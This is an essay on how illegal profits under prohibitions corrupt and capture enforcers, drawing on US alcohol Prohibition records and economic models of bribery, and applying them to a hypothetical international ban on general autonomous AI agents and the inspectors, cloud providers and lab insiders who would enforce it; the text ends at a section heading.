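# How prohibition profits corrupt and capture enforcers, and whether a ban on autonomous AI agents would face the same problem

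## Bans, illegal profits and the people who enforce bans

A prohibition is a law that forbids people to make, sell or use something that some of them would pay for. It depends on police officers, customs inspectors and prosecutors to enforce it, and often on private employees whose records the state uses. It also creates illegal profits, and lawbreakers can spend some of those profits to corrupt the people who enforce it.

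Roy Olmstead's smuggling business in Seattle is a well-documented case from the 1920s, when the US Constitution banned the trade in alcohol. Olmstead was a police lieutenant until March 1920, when federal agents recognised him at a dock where his gang was unloading Canadian whisky. The police force dismissed him, a court fined him $500, and he took up smuggling full time, according to HistoryLink's *Olmstead, Roy (1886-1966)*. The Supreme Court's 1928 opinion in his case, reproduced by Justia, describes a business with at least fifty employees, two seagoing ships, a ranch with an underground store, and a central office that took orders by telephone. Twelve partners had invested a total of $21,000, and in a bad month they sold $176,000 worth of liquor. The federal wiretaps that helped convict Olmstead also recorded his dealings with the Seattle police, including messages that got arrested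 gang members released and promises to pay officers as soon as the chance arose.

It took federal agents to put Olmstead in prison, with the help of telephone taps, an informant from inside the gang and a boat seized by Canadian customs.

When do the illegal profits from a ban corrupt its enforcers, and what prevents this? The question also applies to one proposed response to the dangers of advanced AI, an international ban on building or running general autonomous agents. These are AI systems that pursue broad goals over long periods and choose their own steps with little human direction. Such a ban (an "agent ban") would also need enforcers, and an illegal agent might be worth much more to its owner than a shipload of smuggled whisky.

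### How a ban creates profit

While a trade is legal, competition keeps the price near the cost of making and delivering the goods, because a seller who charges much more loses customers. A ban drives out law-abiding sellers, but many buyers remain. The remaining sellers have fewer rivals but take on new costs from hiding goods, losing some to seizure, paying lawyers and spending time in jail. The price rises until it covers those costs for enough sellers to meet the remaining demand, and sellers with lower costs keep the difference. Prohibition profit is this extra income, which sellers earn because the ban keeps law-abiding rivals out.

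Some made-up figures show why part of the illegal profit tends to flow to enforcers. Suppose a case of whisky costs $20 and would sell for $22 in a legal market, but the ban drives the price to $70. A smuggler pays $20 for the liquor and $15 for boats, drivers and hiding places, and loses on average another $20 a case to seizures, fines and prison. That leaves a profit of $15, compared with $2 before the ban. Now suppose one police captain can make the seizures and arrests stop. The captain's cooperation is worth up to $20 a case, more than the smuggler's $15 profit. At 200 cases a day, the volume Olmstead's firm reached at times, the smuggler could pay the captain $4,000 a day without being worse off. Stricter enforcement makes this worse in one respect, because extra patrols that double the expected loss per case also double what a smuggler would pay to be rid of them.

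The Wickersham Commission, which President Herbert Hoover appointed in 1929 to study law enforcement, saw the same link in practice. Its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) described profits on a par with those of the most important legitimate industries and said this margin "makes lavish expenditure in corruption possible."

Not every ban produces so much money. Where buyers have a legal substitute that is nearly as good, few will pay $70, and the smuggler has little to share with a captain. Competition among lawbreakers also reduces profits. According to HistoryLink, Olmstead bought in bulk, avoided a Canadian export tax by declaring that his cargoes were bound for Mexico, and sold at 30 percent below other smugglers, many of whom went out of business.

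Users can earn prohibition profits too. A drinker has nothing left to sell once the whisky is gone, but a banned machine or program keeps producing things for its owner, who competes against firms that obey the ban. For AI agents, this gain to users probably matters more than black-market sales.

### Bribery, extortion and capture

Corruption usually means abusing an entrusted position for private gain. An enforcer here is anyone whose action or report a ban depends on, whether a public official or a private employee. Corrupt exchanges with enforcers differ in who starts them, how long they last and how high up they reach.

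Bribery is paying an enforcer to overlook, permit or assist a violation. George Remus, a Chicago lawyer, bought whisky distilleries and a drug business so that he could hold liquor legally as medicine, then had his own shipments hijacked and sold the contents to bootleggers. He bribed police and other officials extensively along the way, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*. Extortion starts with the enforcer, who demands money under threat of using official power: a patrolman tells a bar owner to pay or face a raid. (The example is invented, and the bar owner in it might be selling nothing but lemonade.)

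A protection payment is a regular payment that buys continued non-enforcement. The Wickersham Commission wrote of the "systematic collection of tribute" from the liquor trade for political purposes. Such a payment could be protection or extortion, depending on what the collector threatened, and court records do not always show which it was.

Capture is slower than corruption and need not break any law. It is a lasting shift in an enforcement body towards the interests of those it polices, usually called regulatory capture when the body is a regulator. Under Prohibition, businesses needed federal permits to handle industrial alcohol. The commission found that when officials tried to revoke permits that holders had abused, the holders often went to local politicians, whose pressure suspended, hampered or stopped enforcement in the area. Asking a politician for help is lawful, but if it works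 every time, the permit office ends up serving the permit holders.

State capture reaches the politicians, judges or commanders who direct enforcement. The commission pointed to conspiracy prosecutions that sometimes involved the police, prosecutors and administrators of whole communities. Capture makes dismissal a less reliable remedy, because the captain who could dismiss a patrolman for taking bribes, or the official who appoints the captain, may be taking them too.

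### Alcohol and drugs: the two large precedents

The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. It banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquor for drinking. Drinking stayed legal, and households could keep liquor they had stocked beforehand. In October 1919, Congress passed the National Prohibition Act, known as the Volstead Act, which applied the ban to any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol but allowed alcohol for industry, medicine and religious services within limits. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the amendment gave the federal government and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban, and some states did little enforcement.

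At first, the Bureau of Internal Revenue, the tax office within the Treasury, enforced Prohibition at the federal level, while the Customs Bureau and the Coast Guard watched the borders. The Wickersham Commission thought the new force was badly suited to its task. It judged that pay too low to be attractive and appointments that bypassed the civil service rules had created conditions conducive to bribery. Hundreds of employees were dismissed for cause in the first six years.

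In 1927 a separate Bureau of Prohibition took over enforcement within the Treasury and set out to train and professionalise its agents. It employed 4,300 people at its peak, according to *Bureau of Prohibition U.S. Department of Treasury 1927-1930*, a short history by ATF, the US agency that now polices alcohol, tobacco, firearms and explosives. Congress put prohibition officers under civil service rules that year and moved enforcement to the Department of Justice in 1930. When Hoover passed on the commission's report, he noted that the commission credited both changes with a continued improvement in federal enforcement but still found conditions in the country as a whole unsatisfactory. The Twenty-First Amendment repealed the ban on 5 December 1933. The government then dismantled the enforcement bodies, and according to ATF the agents returned to the Treasury to work in a new Alcohol Tax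 Unit.

Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of enforcing Prohibition, told a Senate committee in 1926 that the main source of bootleg liquor was industrial alcohol diverted from the legal trade. When a ban leaves a large legal trade in place, people have to guard against such diversion, which gives illegal traders a reason to bribe permit clerks and warehouse guards as well as the police.

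International drug control also provides for lawful supply, since hospitals need morphine. It rests on three United Nations conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988. The International Narcotics Control Board, an independent body that INCB (2024) calls "quasi-judicial", promotes and monitors governments' compliance with them. Atasoy (2025), in *Statement by Prof. Sevil Atasoy, President, International Narcotics Control Board (INCB)*, spoke of "near-universal adherence", and the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 192 parties to the 1988 convention on drug trafficking. It also lists 192 parties to the UN Convention against Corruption, so joining a treaty is evidently easy for a government. Each country's own police, customs officers and courts still handle arrests and seizures. An international ban on AI agents would probably resemble this arrangement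 more than it would American Prohibition.

### AI services and the profitable agent

Whether a ban on AI agents would create much prohibition profit depends on what people could do legally without agents. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case that they could do nearly everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out a model called comprehensive AI services, in which each system performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a text or steering a car.

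Drexler's argument starts with AI research and development, which consists of tasks (designing a network, preparing training data, testing the result) that developers can automate one after another. As they do, they become able to produce a new service for almost any new need. Drexler holds that this ability already is general intelligence, at the level of the whole system, and that no single machine with goals of its own has to appear along the way. On this view, agents are one class of product among many, and a customer could order one with stable and bounded abilities, just as they could order a translator.

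The model mainly describes where AI development was heading. Drexler (2019) called it "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop that January. The prescriptive part advises developers to keep to the services pattern because it is safer and no slower. The report recommends guidelines that would not slow competitive development, and it does not propose a ban.

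Drexler argues that there would be little profit to tempt someone into building a general agent anyway. Customers want results, such as a spacecraft design or a proved theorem, and a well-coordinated set of services can deliver them, so a self-directed agent adds risk but little that anyone would buy. Skeptics reply that the services model is slow and expensive because humans choose the tasks and check the important results. A trading firm whose agent acts without waiting for approval may beat a rival whose services wait for it. Drexler responds that human oversight need not hold back AI research and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines.

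Later developments have made Drexler's original position harder to defend. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report by someone who still accepts much of it, objects that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. If the same model can run both a translation service and an agent, the agent costs little extra to make, and even a modest advantage could cover that cost.

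Drexler concedes much of the point. He writes that advanced services would lower the barriers to building general agents, that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that such agents will probably appear "unless actively prevented". He attributes this to the widespread wish to realise an old dream and does not mention profit. In a later restatement, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he went further and allowed that, if the services model is right, dangerous agents of superhuman ability might arise fairly easily, "and perhaps unavoidably." The case for a ban arises because, if general agents are dangerous, easy to make and attractive to somebody, advice will not stop every developer from building one.

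The dispute also affects how much money is available for bribes. Let *V* be what a firm could earn in a year with an illegal agent, *S* what it could earn with the best legal services, and *h* the yearly cost of hiding the agent, excluding bribes. The firm's gain from breaking the ban is *V* − *S* − *h*. If Drexler is right, *V* barely exceeds *S*, so the firm would gain almost nothing it could use for bribes. A hobbyist or an ideologue might still build an agent, but would have to bribe inspectors from savings. If Drexler is wrong and *V* exceeds *S* by even a few percent, the difference could be enormous for a very large firm. Lawbreakers would therefore have the most money for bribes if legal services are a poor substitute for agents, which is also when the temptation to build agents is strongest.

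### The people an agent ban would depend on

Three groups would do most of the watching, and two of them would be largely private employees.

Inspectors would work for a government or an international body. They could visit data centres, count the specialised chips, compare electricity use with declared activity, and ask to examine records of what the machines had been running. They could report violations and, if the rule allowed it, order a shutdown. But they would see only what the site's owner let them see. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the conspirators who drained more than 30,000 gallons from a government-supervised whisky warehouse in St. Louis refilled the barrels with alcohol and water and kept one barrel of real whisky for the government's taster. The taster arrived when none of them was there, and a night watchman, whom they had neither bribed nor told of the plan,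 opened a different barrel.

Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres. A provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, and it can cut the customer off. It may know much less about what the customer is computing, particularly if the customer encrypts the work. An agent can run on the same chips as a lawful service, so the provider's records might show a large job but not whether it was legal.

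Lab insiders, meaning an AI developer's employees or contractors with access to its models, code or internal records, could often tell whether a system is an agent or a service. They can see what instructions it receives, how long it runs unattended and whether anyone approves its steps, which is roughly what separates the two. They could refuse to work on a banned agent, or report it. Some insiders could also do damage that an inspector usually cannot, because they have access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Members of Seattle's police Dry Squad took bribes and sometimes stole confiscated liquor and sold it themselves, and an insider with access to the weights could similarly steal a copy and sell it.

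No country has outlawed general autonomous agents, and no treaty forbids them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement that would restrict advanced AI development more broadly, but it remains a proposal. There is therefore no record of how inspectors, cloud providers or lab insiders behave under a ban on agents. The available evidence comes from older bans, cases under existing AI rules, estimates of what an illegal agent might be worth, and published plans for checking compliance.

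## Economic theory of when an enforcer takes a bribe

The smuggler in the whisky example could afford to pay a police captain up to $20 a case to stop the seizures. Whether the captain would accept depends on what they had to lose. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, the economists Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that governments pay enforcers enough that a bribe is not worth the risk of dismissal.

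### The honesty condition

Suppose an enforcer earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in the next best job. Someone offers a bribe *b*, and the enforcer's superiors detect bribes with probability *p*. In Olken's version, from the slides for *14.770*, an MIT economics course, an enforcer who is caught loses the job and the bribe and earns *v* instead.

An honest enforcer gets *w* for certain. A corrupt one gets *w* + *b* with probability 1 − *p*, and *v* with probability *p*. Honesty therefore pays at least as well when

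*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*).

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*w* from both sides leaves *pw* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Moving *pv* to the left and dividing by *p* gives the honesty condition:

*w* − *v* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b*/*p*.

The difference *w* − *v* is the premium in an efficiency wage, which is pay set above what the enforcer could earn elsewhere so that dismissal is costly. The premium must equal the bribe multiplied by the odds of getting away with it. If superiors detect half of all bribes, the odds are even, so the premium must equal the bribe. If they detect one in ten, it must be nine times the bribe.

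One bribe in Philadelphia during Prohibition was $800 a month, or $9,600 a year. With a detection rate of 10 percent, the premium for a bribe of that size comes to 0.9 × $9,600 / 0.1, or $86,400, about 31 times a Prohibition agent's top salary of $2,800. Better detection could in principle have made up for low pay, but even an agent with no other prospects (*v* = 0) would have needed to face a 77 percent chance of detection before a $2,800 job was worth more than the bribe.

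Detection may also depend on how many colleagues are corrupt, since officers who take bribes have little reason to report each other. Olken shows that two forces with the same pay and rules can therefore have very different levels of corruption. Suppose the chance of detection equals the share of officers who are honest, and the premium is a quarter of the bribe. An officer then does better to stay honest only if the chance of detection is at least 80 percent. If one officer in ten is corrupt, the chance is 90 percent, and the corrupt officer does better to stop. If three in ten are corrupt, it is 70 percent, so more officers start taking bribes, the chance of detection falls further, and eventually all of them take bribes. A short crackdown that pushed the share of corrupt officers below 20 percent could therefore have a lasting effect, as could a short lapse in enforcement that pushed it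 above 20 percent.

### Careers, pensions and the sale of jobs

The $86,400 figure assumes that a dismissed enforcer loses only one year's premium. An enforcer with a long career ahead would also lose the premiums of all later years. Each year's premium can therefore be much smaller, as long as the present value of everything the enforcer would forfeit reaches $86,400. The table shows the yearly premium needed to deter the same $9,600 bribe at 5 percent interest, for an enforcer who would otherwise stay honest until retirement.

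| Chance of detection | Only one year's premium at stake | Level premium, 20 years left | Yearly premium if a final payment is also at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $86,400 | $6,603 | $4,114 |
| 25% | $28,800 | $2,201 | $1,371 |
| 50% | $9,600 | $734 | $457 |
| 90% | $1,067 | $82 | $51 |

A level premium deters bribery less as retirement approaches. The $6,603 a year that is just enough with 20 years to go is worth about $30,000 in total with five years left. In the last year, an enforcer risks a single payment of $6,603 for a nine in ten chance of keeping a $9,600 bribe. A company can also promise an official a well-paid job after retirement, when the official no longer has a post to lose.

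The remedy is to work backwards from the last year, when the enforcer must have the full $86,400 at stake as a pension or final payment that a corrupt enforcer forfeits. This payment also discourages bribes in earlier years, but a distant payment is worth less today, so a smaller yearly premium has to make up the difference. The last column of the table shows that premium, which at a 10 percent detection rate is still more than a Prohibition agent's entire salary.

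Premiums on this scale would make enforcers rich at public expense. Becker and Stigler proposed charging each recruit an entrance fee equal to the value of the extra pay, so that enforcers would earn no more over a career than in other work. Olken points out that the state could then save on audits by letting *p* fall towards zero and raising the fee to compensate. But few recruits in the 1920s could have raised $86,400, and a state that collects large fees has a reason to dismiss honest enforcers on a pretext and sell their jobs again.

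Private firms spend a lot on watching their employees, even though this reasoning favours little monitoring and very large penalties. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz, Lang and Summers thought the most plausible reasons were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. Both reasons also help explain why an employer might pay a wage premium instead of demanding a bond.

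Forfeitable pensions exist, particularly for police officers. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, treat them as efficiency wages and report that American states with stronger forfeiture laws seem to have less police misconduct, though they call this evidence casual. A pension deters misconduct only if the officer stands to lose it. Samuel In, a Los Angeles building inspector, was sentenced to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes but kept a pension of $72,000 a year, according to Reason's *Los Angeles Inspector Convicted of Bribery Keeps $72,000 Pension*. California's forfeiture law for public employees convicted of felonies did not cover the city's pension plan.

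New Jersey's law is stricter. A public employee convicted of official bribery loses the whole pension, while for most other misconduct a pension board decides how much to take. Yet the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes almost 60 members of the police and fire pension system who had records of misconduct and were drawing pensions. The board had never held the required review of honorable service for 21 of them. It has since reviewed almost all of the 21 and taken part of the pension from three.

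Many of the local officials who were supposed to report misconduct to the pension system did not understand that role, and some police employers had signed settlements that deliberately kept information from the board. The comptroller's examples include beatings, harassment and interference in investigations, so they are little direct evidence about bribery. But if an employer lets a corrupt officer retire quietly, the officer also avoids the conviction that would trigger automatic forfeiture. In the honesty condition, *p* must be the chance that the enforcer actually loses the money, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody finds out.

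An American cloud provider enforcing a ban could not threaten to take away its employees' vested pensions, because US federal law protects private-sector pensions from forfeiture for misconduct once they have vested. It could still withhold shares that had not yet vested.

### Paying enforcers out of fines

Becker and Stigler's second proposal, which did not depend on wages, was to let private individuals and firms investigate violations and prosecute the offenders. Whoever won the case would keep the whole fine. An enforcer who lost would repay the defendant's legal costs, as Landes and Posner (1974) explain in *The Private Enforcement of Law*.

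Suppose an enforcer who reports an offender receives the full $10,000 fine. The enforcer would refuse any bribe below $10,000, because reporting the offender pays more, and the offender would not offer more than $10,000. If they settled privately at $10,000, the offender would pay the same amount as in court, so bribery would no longer weaken the law.

Landes and Posner object that this system would enforce the law too much. Since catching offenders is expensive, a government can save money by catching a few and fining them heavily. But a heavy fine gives a private enforcer a reason to go after more offenders, and he spends more on the search than society gains from it. England relied on private enforcers for centuries, paying them bounties or a share of the fines, and gradually abandoned this in the nineteenth century.

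The reward also has to be close to the fine. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, show that if the reward is below the fine, the offender and the enforcer can both gain from a bribe. Competition between enforcers can prevent this if many of them know about the offence, because an offender who pays one can still be prosecuted by another. Competition does not help when only one enforcer knows, which would be the case under an agent ban if only a cloud provider could see how a customer used its computers.

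If enforcers' reward is higher than the fine, they can pay people to commit crimes, turn them in and keep the difference. Garoupa and Klerman call this collusion.

### Why bribes weaken a law, and what rewards do

Most public enforcers do not keep the fines, so an offender can usually bribe them for less than the official penalty. If the fine is $10,000 and the two sides split the saving equally, the bribe is $5,000. The offender still pays something, which is why *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) describes bribery as diluting deterrence.

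In their main numerical example, people can gain anything from nothing to $2,000 by breaking a law. The fine is $10,000 and enforcers catch 11 percent of offenders. Without corruption, the expected fine is $1,100, so everyone who would gain less than that obeys the law. With corruption, enforcers always accept a $7,000 bribe from the offenders they catch, and they extort the same amount from innocent people by threatening to frame them. An offender then expects to pay $770 in bribes. An innocent person has a 3.3 percent chance of being threatened and so expects to pay $231. Breaking the law therefore adds only $539 to a person's expected payments, and the share of people who break it rises from 45 to 73 percent.

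In this model, the fine cannot be raised because it already equals everything the offender owns. Where there is room to raise it, the offender pays a larger bribe, but the honesty condition also becomes harder to meet because the enforcer's wage has not gone up.

The state can instead reward enforcers for reporting violations. An enforcer who takes a bribe then gives up the reward, which leaves less for the two sides to share. Let *f* be the fine for the offence, *r* the reward, *q* the chance that the state discovers the bribe, and *F* the total of the fines that both sides would then pay for bribery. They can reach a deal only if

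*qF* < *f* − *r*.

If bribery has a 10 percent chance of discovery and each party to a bribe faces a $10,000 fine, the state must offer enforcers a reward of $8,000 for reporting an offender to stop all bribery. A reward that large would tempt enforcers to report innocent people. In the example, the state exposes 6 percent of false reports and fines the enforcer $10,000, so framing becomes profitable once the reward exceeds $638. The best policy sets the reward at $638, which ends framing and extortion, but every offender caught still pays a bribe.

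Although bribery continues, that policy raises the expected cost of breaking the law from $539 to $935. The bribe rises to $7,546 because the offender has to compensate the enforcer for the lost reward and the risk of punishment. The offender now risks punishment for bribery too. This is why Polinsky and Shavell argue for fighting bribery even when the state cannot afford to eliminate it.

However, the argument is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Only about $95 of the $396 increase comes from the reward and the penalties for bribery. Another $231 comes from ending extortion, and about $70 comes from catching 12 percent of offenders instead of 11.

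The best policy also depends on who has more bargaining power and how easily enforcers can frame people. When enforcers have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame anyone, the best reward in the model is 96 percent of the fine. That ends bribery but not the extortion of innocent people. In the model, it is also best not to punish extortion, because an enforcer who can no longer extort money from an innocent person will frame that person for the reward. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this result may not hold if framing takes effort or if some enforcers are bluffing.

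### Groups that can bribe and threaten

Refusing a bribe is sometimes dangerous. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that an enforcer who refuses simply keeps the job and the salary. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group involved in the drug trade, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models officials who face this kind of pressure. Its title means "silver or lead", the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. Groups can also threaten officials without violence, through malicious lawsuits and smear campaigns.

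Suppose an official would require a $10,000 bribe to make up for the guilt, secrecy and risk of doing a corrupt favour. A group that can only offer money must pay the full $10,000, while a group that can also threaten $6,000 worth of harm needs to pay only $4,000. In general, the bribe plus the threatened harm must equal the bribe the official would require without a threat. The group saves money on every bribe, and it has to carry out the threat only against officials who refuse.

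Anything that makes officials easier to threaten, such as weak policing or newspapers that will print a smear for money, allows groups with less to gain to start pressuring them. Corruption becomes more common but bribes get smaller, so an investigator who found only small payments might wrongly conclude that there was little corruption.

Threats also affect who takes the job. If the official's salary is $50,000, refusing the bribe leaves the official with the equivalent of $44,000 after the $6,000 of harm. Accepting it also leaves $44,000, because the $4,000 bribe falls $6,000 short of the $10,000 cost of accepting. Someone who could earn $45,000 elsewhere will not apply. When groups can only bribe, the official ends up with the equivalent of $50,000 either way, so corruption does not drive able people away. Worse officials may then provide weaker law enforcement, which makes later threats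 easier to carry out.

Higher pay works differently in the bribe-or-threat model than in Becker and Stigler's. In the basic version, officials keep their salary whether they accept or refuse a bribe, so a raise attracts better candidates but doesn't make officials more likely to refuse. Pay does affect the decision when courts can catch and remove officials who take bribes.

Dal Bó and colleagues add such courts to study legal immunity, which shelters corrupt officials from prosecution but also protects honest ones from false charges. The courts determine which effect is larger. The next table applies their formulas to illustrative figures to find the smallest bribe an official would accept. The salary is $50,000, the moral cost of the favour is $10,000, and the group threatens false charges that would do $12,000 of harm if they succeeded.

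| Share of corrupt officials caught, and of false charges thrown out | Smallest bribe without immunity | Smallest bribe with full immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,667 | $10,000 |
| 80% | $238,000 | $10,000 |

Immunity more than doubles the cost of corrupting an official when courts are weak, but it removes most of the official's reason to refuse when courts are good. In the full model, where the group also chooses how severe its threat should be, immunity still reduces corruption where justice is ineffective and increases it where justice works well.

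In 2002 the International Monetary Fund pressed Argentina to give its central bank's directors legal immunity, at a time when banks could easily take legal action against their regulators. Congress refused, and the bank's president resigned. International officials commonly have immunity for their official acts, so inspectors under an agent ban might well have it too, but it would not protect them from violence.

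### Honest supervisors and people who refuse any sum

These calculations assume that enforcers know the odds, that they weigh gains and losses in money, and that someone at the top is honest. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the officers who look for bribery do not take bribes themselves. If a supervisor shares in the payments, *p* falls towards zero and no affordable premium will keep the subordinate honest.

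Conscience is harder to put into the equations. Suppose taking a bribe costs an enforcer a fixed amount *m* in guilt or shame, whether or not anyone finds out. The honesty condition becomes

*w* − *v* ≥ [(1 − *p*)*b* − *m*]/*p*.

In the Philadelphia example, an enforcer whose guilt was equivalent to $8,640 a year would have refused the $9,600 bribe without any wage premium. The $86,400 premium therefore applies to someone who feels no guilt, and many real agents would have needed less. But refusing a bribe ten times as large would take ten times as much guilt, so a fixed amount of guilt offers little protection against very large bribes.

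Dahan Katz and Libson (2024), in *The Impact of the Size of Bribes on Criminal Sanctions*, also consider the smallest bribe for which an official will betray the public interest. Contrary to the usual view, they argue that officials who take larger bribes should receive lighter punishments, because holding out for a large sum shows more resistance than accepting a small one. Deterrence is a reason for the opposite policy, since under the honesty condition a larger bribe requires a larger expected loss to deter it.

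Some officials may refuse a bribe of any size. Dal Bó and colleagues assume, but do not estimate, a share of officials who cannot accept a corrupt offer. These could be people of unlimited honesty, or officials whom a superior or a journalist is watching at the time. The difference matters for a ban on AI agents because a company can wait until no one is watching. If one inspector in ten would refuse any sum and report the offer, bribing a whole team of ten would be risky however much money the company had, but if only one in a thousand would, the company could bribe most such teams.

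## Official records of American Prohibition, 1920 to 1933

From the start of Prohibition to June 1930, the federal Prohibition service made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, about one for every eleven appointments, according to figures the Wickersham Commission published in 1931. Another 11,982 left without any finding against them, and the remaining 4,386 still worked there. Nobody recorded how many agents turned down bribes.

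The grounds for dismissal included bribery, extortion, theft, forgery, perjury and breaking the Prohibition law itself. The commission gave no breakdown, so some of the 1,604 may never have taken a bribe. Many people who took bribes are missing from the count, either because nobody caught them or because they worked for the customs service, the Coast Guard or a local police force. The commission thought it impossible to say what share of the actual offences its figures represented.

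### Dismissals, turnover and pay

The table shows figures for years ending on 30 June. Turnover is the percentage of enforcement jobs in which one person replaced another.

| Year to June | Staff at year end | Dismissed for cause | Dismissals per 100 staff | Turnover in enforcement jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2,239 | 30 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 1921 | 2,285 | 194 | 8.5 | 96% |
| 1922 | 3,573 | 158 | 4.4 | 50% |
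| 1923 | 3,288 | 197 | 6.0 | 48% |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 159 | 4.9 | 28% |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 182 | 5.1 | 24% |
| 1926 | 3,390 | 108 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 196 | 4.9 | 38% |
| 1928 | 3,846 | 197 | 5.1 | 34% |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 98 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9 | 23% |

The dismissal rates are based on the whole staff, including clerks, because the yearly dismissals add up to the total for the whole service. On average, the service dismissed 4.2 of every 100 employees a year. About 64 percent of the staff worked in enforcement, so if everyone dismissed had worked there, the average would be 6.6 per 100 enforcement employees.

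The counts are not exact. Lincoln Andrews of the Treasury wrote in March 1926 that the service had removed 875 people for cause by that February, but the yearly figures already add up to 920 by June 1925. Courts convicted 148 employees over roughly the same period, some of them for drunkenness and disorderly conduct. At most about one in six of the dismissed employees were also convicted, so for most the main penalty was losing the job.

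Prohibition agents were poorly paid. In July 1920, 839 of the 943 agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and only three earned more than $3,000. By 1930 agents started at $2,300 and could work up to $2,800. The customs officers who patrolled the borders earned $2,100, and enlisted men in the Coast Guard got $36 a month plus food, lodging and uniforms.

Agents also had little reason to expect a long career. Turnover in enforcement jobs averaged 40 percent a year, so a typical job changed hands every two and a half years. Turnover reached 96 percent in the year to June 1921, when a new president took office. Few agents therefore stood to lose the years of future pay that make dismissal a strong deterrent.

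Their superiors also changed often. From 1921 to 1925, 184 men held 48 state director posts, so each had about a year on average to learn which agents were corrupt.

Congress could hardly have raised pay enough to match what the illegal liquor trade could offer in bribes. Henry Anderson, a member of the Wickersham Commission, cited an estimate that the trade took in $2 billion to $3 billion a year. One percent of the lower figure is $20 million, more than the service's 1930 budget of about $15 million. Divided among the 2,836 enforcement staff, that $20 million would have come to about $7,000 each, two and a half times the top salary. The estimate is rough, but even if the true figure was half as large, 1 percent of it would have come to more per person than an agent's yearly pay.

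### The civil service reform of 1927

Before civil service rules applied to Prohibition agents, politicians treated the jobs as rewards for their supporters. William Kenyon, another member of the Wickersham Commission, wrote in a separate statement that some of the men these politicians backed had criminal records. Some apparently wanted the job for the graft and boasted about how much they could make.

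Chester Mills, who ran enforcement in a New York district, resisted this. He said politicians had pressed him to hire a man who had recently shot someone in a speakeasy, or illegal bar, and another who had been carrying burglars' tools. Mills dismissed one agent with a criminal record. After Mills left the post, the agent got his job back and kept it until he was indicted for conspiring to break the Prohibition law.

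Kenyon's stories are hard to check. The commission heard its witnesses in secret, without putting them under oath, and it could not compel anyone to appear. Kenyon regretted the secrecy and called for Congress to investigate in public. But Mills had already told much of his story in a national magazine in 1927, under his own name.

If hiring worked as Mills and Kenyon described, it made the low salaries more damaging. A $2,000 salary would attract few able people but might attract someone who expected to double it with bribes.

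The Bureau of Prohibition Act of March 1927 brought in the civil service rules and tied agents' pay to the general federal scale. Employees hired outside the civil service would lose their jobs six months after the act took effect unless they qualified. In April 1927, field staff other than clerks had to take an examination. Of those who took it, 41 percent passed and kept their jobs.

Replacing the people who failed took until the end of 1929. The bureau began its training programme with two-week courses in autumn 1927 and added a correspondence course in February 1930. Of the 2,278 employees whose starting years the commission listed, just over half had joined between the start of 1928 and April 1930.

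The examination tested fitness for the job, and failing it did not show that an agent took bribes. It affected corruption indirectly, by letting the bureau remove a large part of its staff without having to prove anything against them. Any corrupt agents among them would have been counted as ordinary departures, not dismissals.

Dismissals began to fall only after June 1928. There were 197 in the year to that month, then 98 and 85 in the next two years, although the staff grew by 14 percent over those two years. The rate fell from 5.1 to 1.9 per 100 employees.

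A fall of this size could occur either because fewer staff took bribes or because the bureau caught a smaller share of those who did. For example, if 20 percent of the staff take bribes and the bureau catches a quarter of them each year, it dismisses 5 percent of its staff. Dismissals would fall to 2 percent if only 8 percent took bribes and the bureau still caught a quarter of them. They would also fall to 2 percent if 20 percent still took bribes but the bureau caught only one in ten of them.

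Some evidence suggests that agents really did become more honest. The bureau had replaced many of the political appointees, agents earned more than in 1920, and lower turnover made their jobs more secure. The commission also reported that federal prosecutors and judges, who had distrusted the agents for the first seven years, had more confidence in them. Prosecutors saw the agents' work closely, but they could judge how well an agent prepared a case much better than whether he had taken a bribe to ignore another.

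Other evidence suggests that detection was weaker. Between April 1927 and July 1930, 27 districts changed administrators 91 times, and in some districts the average administrator lasted six months. Civil service experts told Kenyon that political interference had continued after the reform and that some of the worst men had the strongest backing. Civil service status may also have made managers more cautious about dismissing people.

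The fact that new agents had had less time to get caught cannot explain much of the fall in dismissals, because the staff of 1921 was newer still and had the highest dismissal rate. Dismissals had also dropped by 41 percent in the year to June 1926, before the reform, but returned to their old level a year later. The fall after 1928 was larger and lasted at least two years.

Some of the improvement was probably real. But Kenyon also described a large city where three breweries made real beer and delivered it openly until at least April 1930. Everyone in the neighbourhood except the Prohibition agents seemed to know about them. If agents were being paid to ignore those breweries, they would not be among the 85 people dismissed that year unless someone had investigated.

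### The trade in permits

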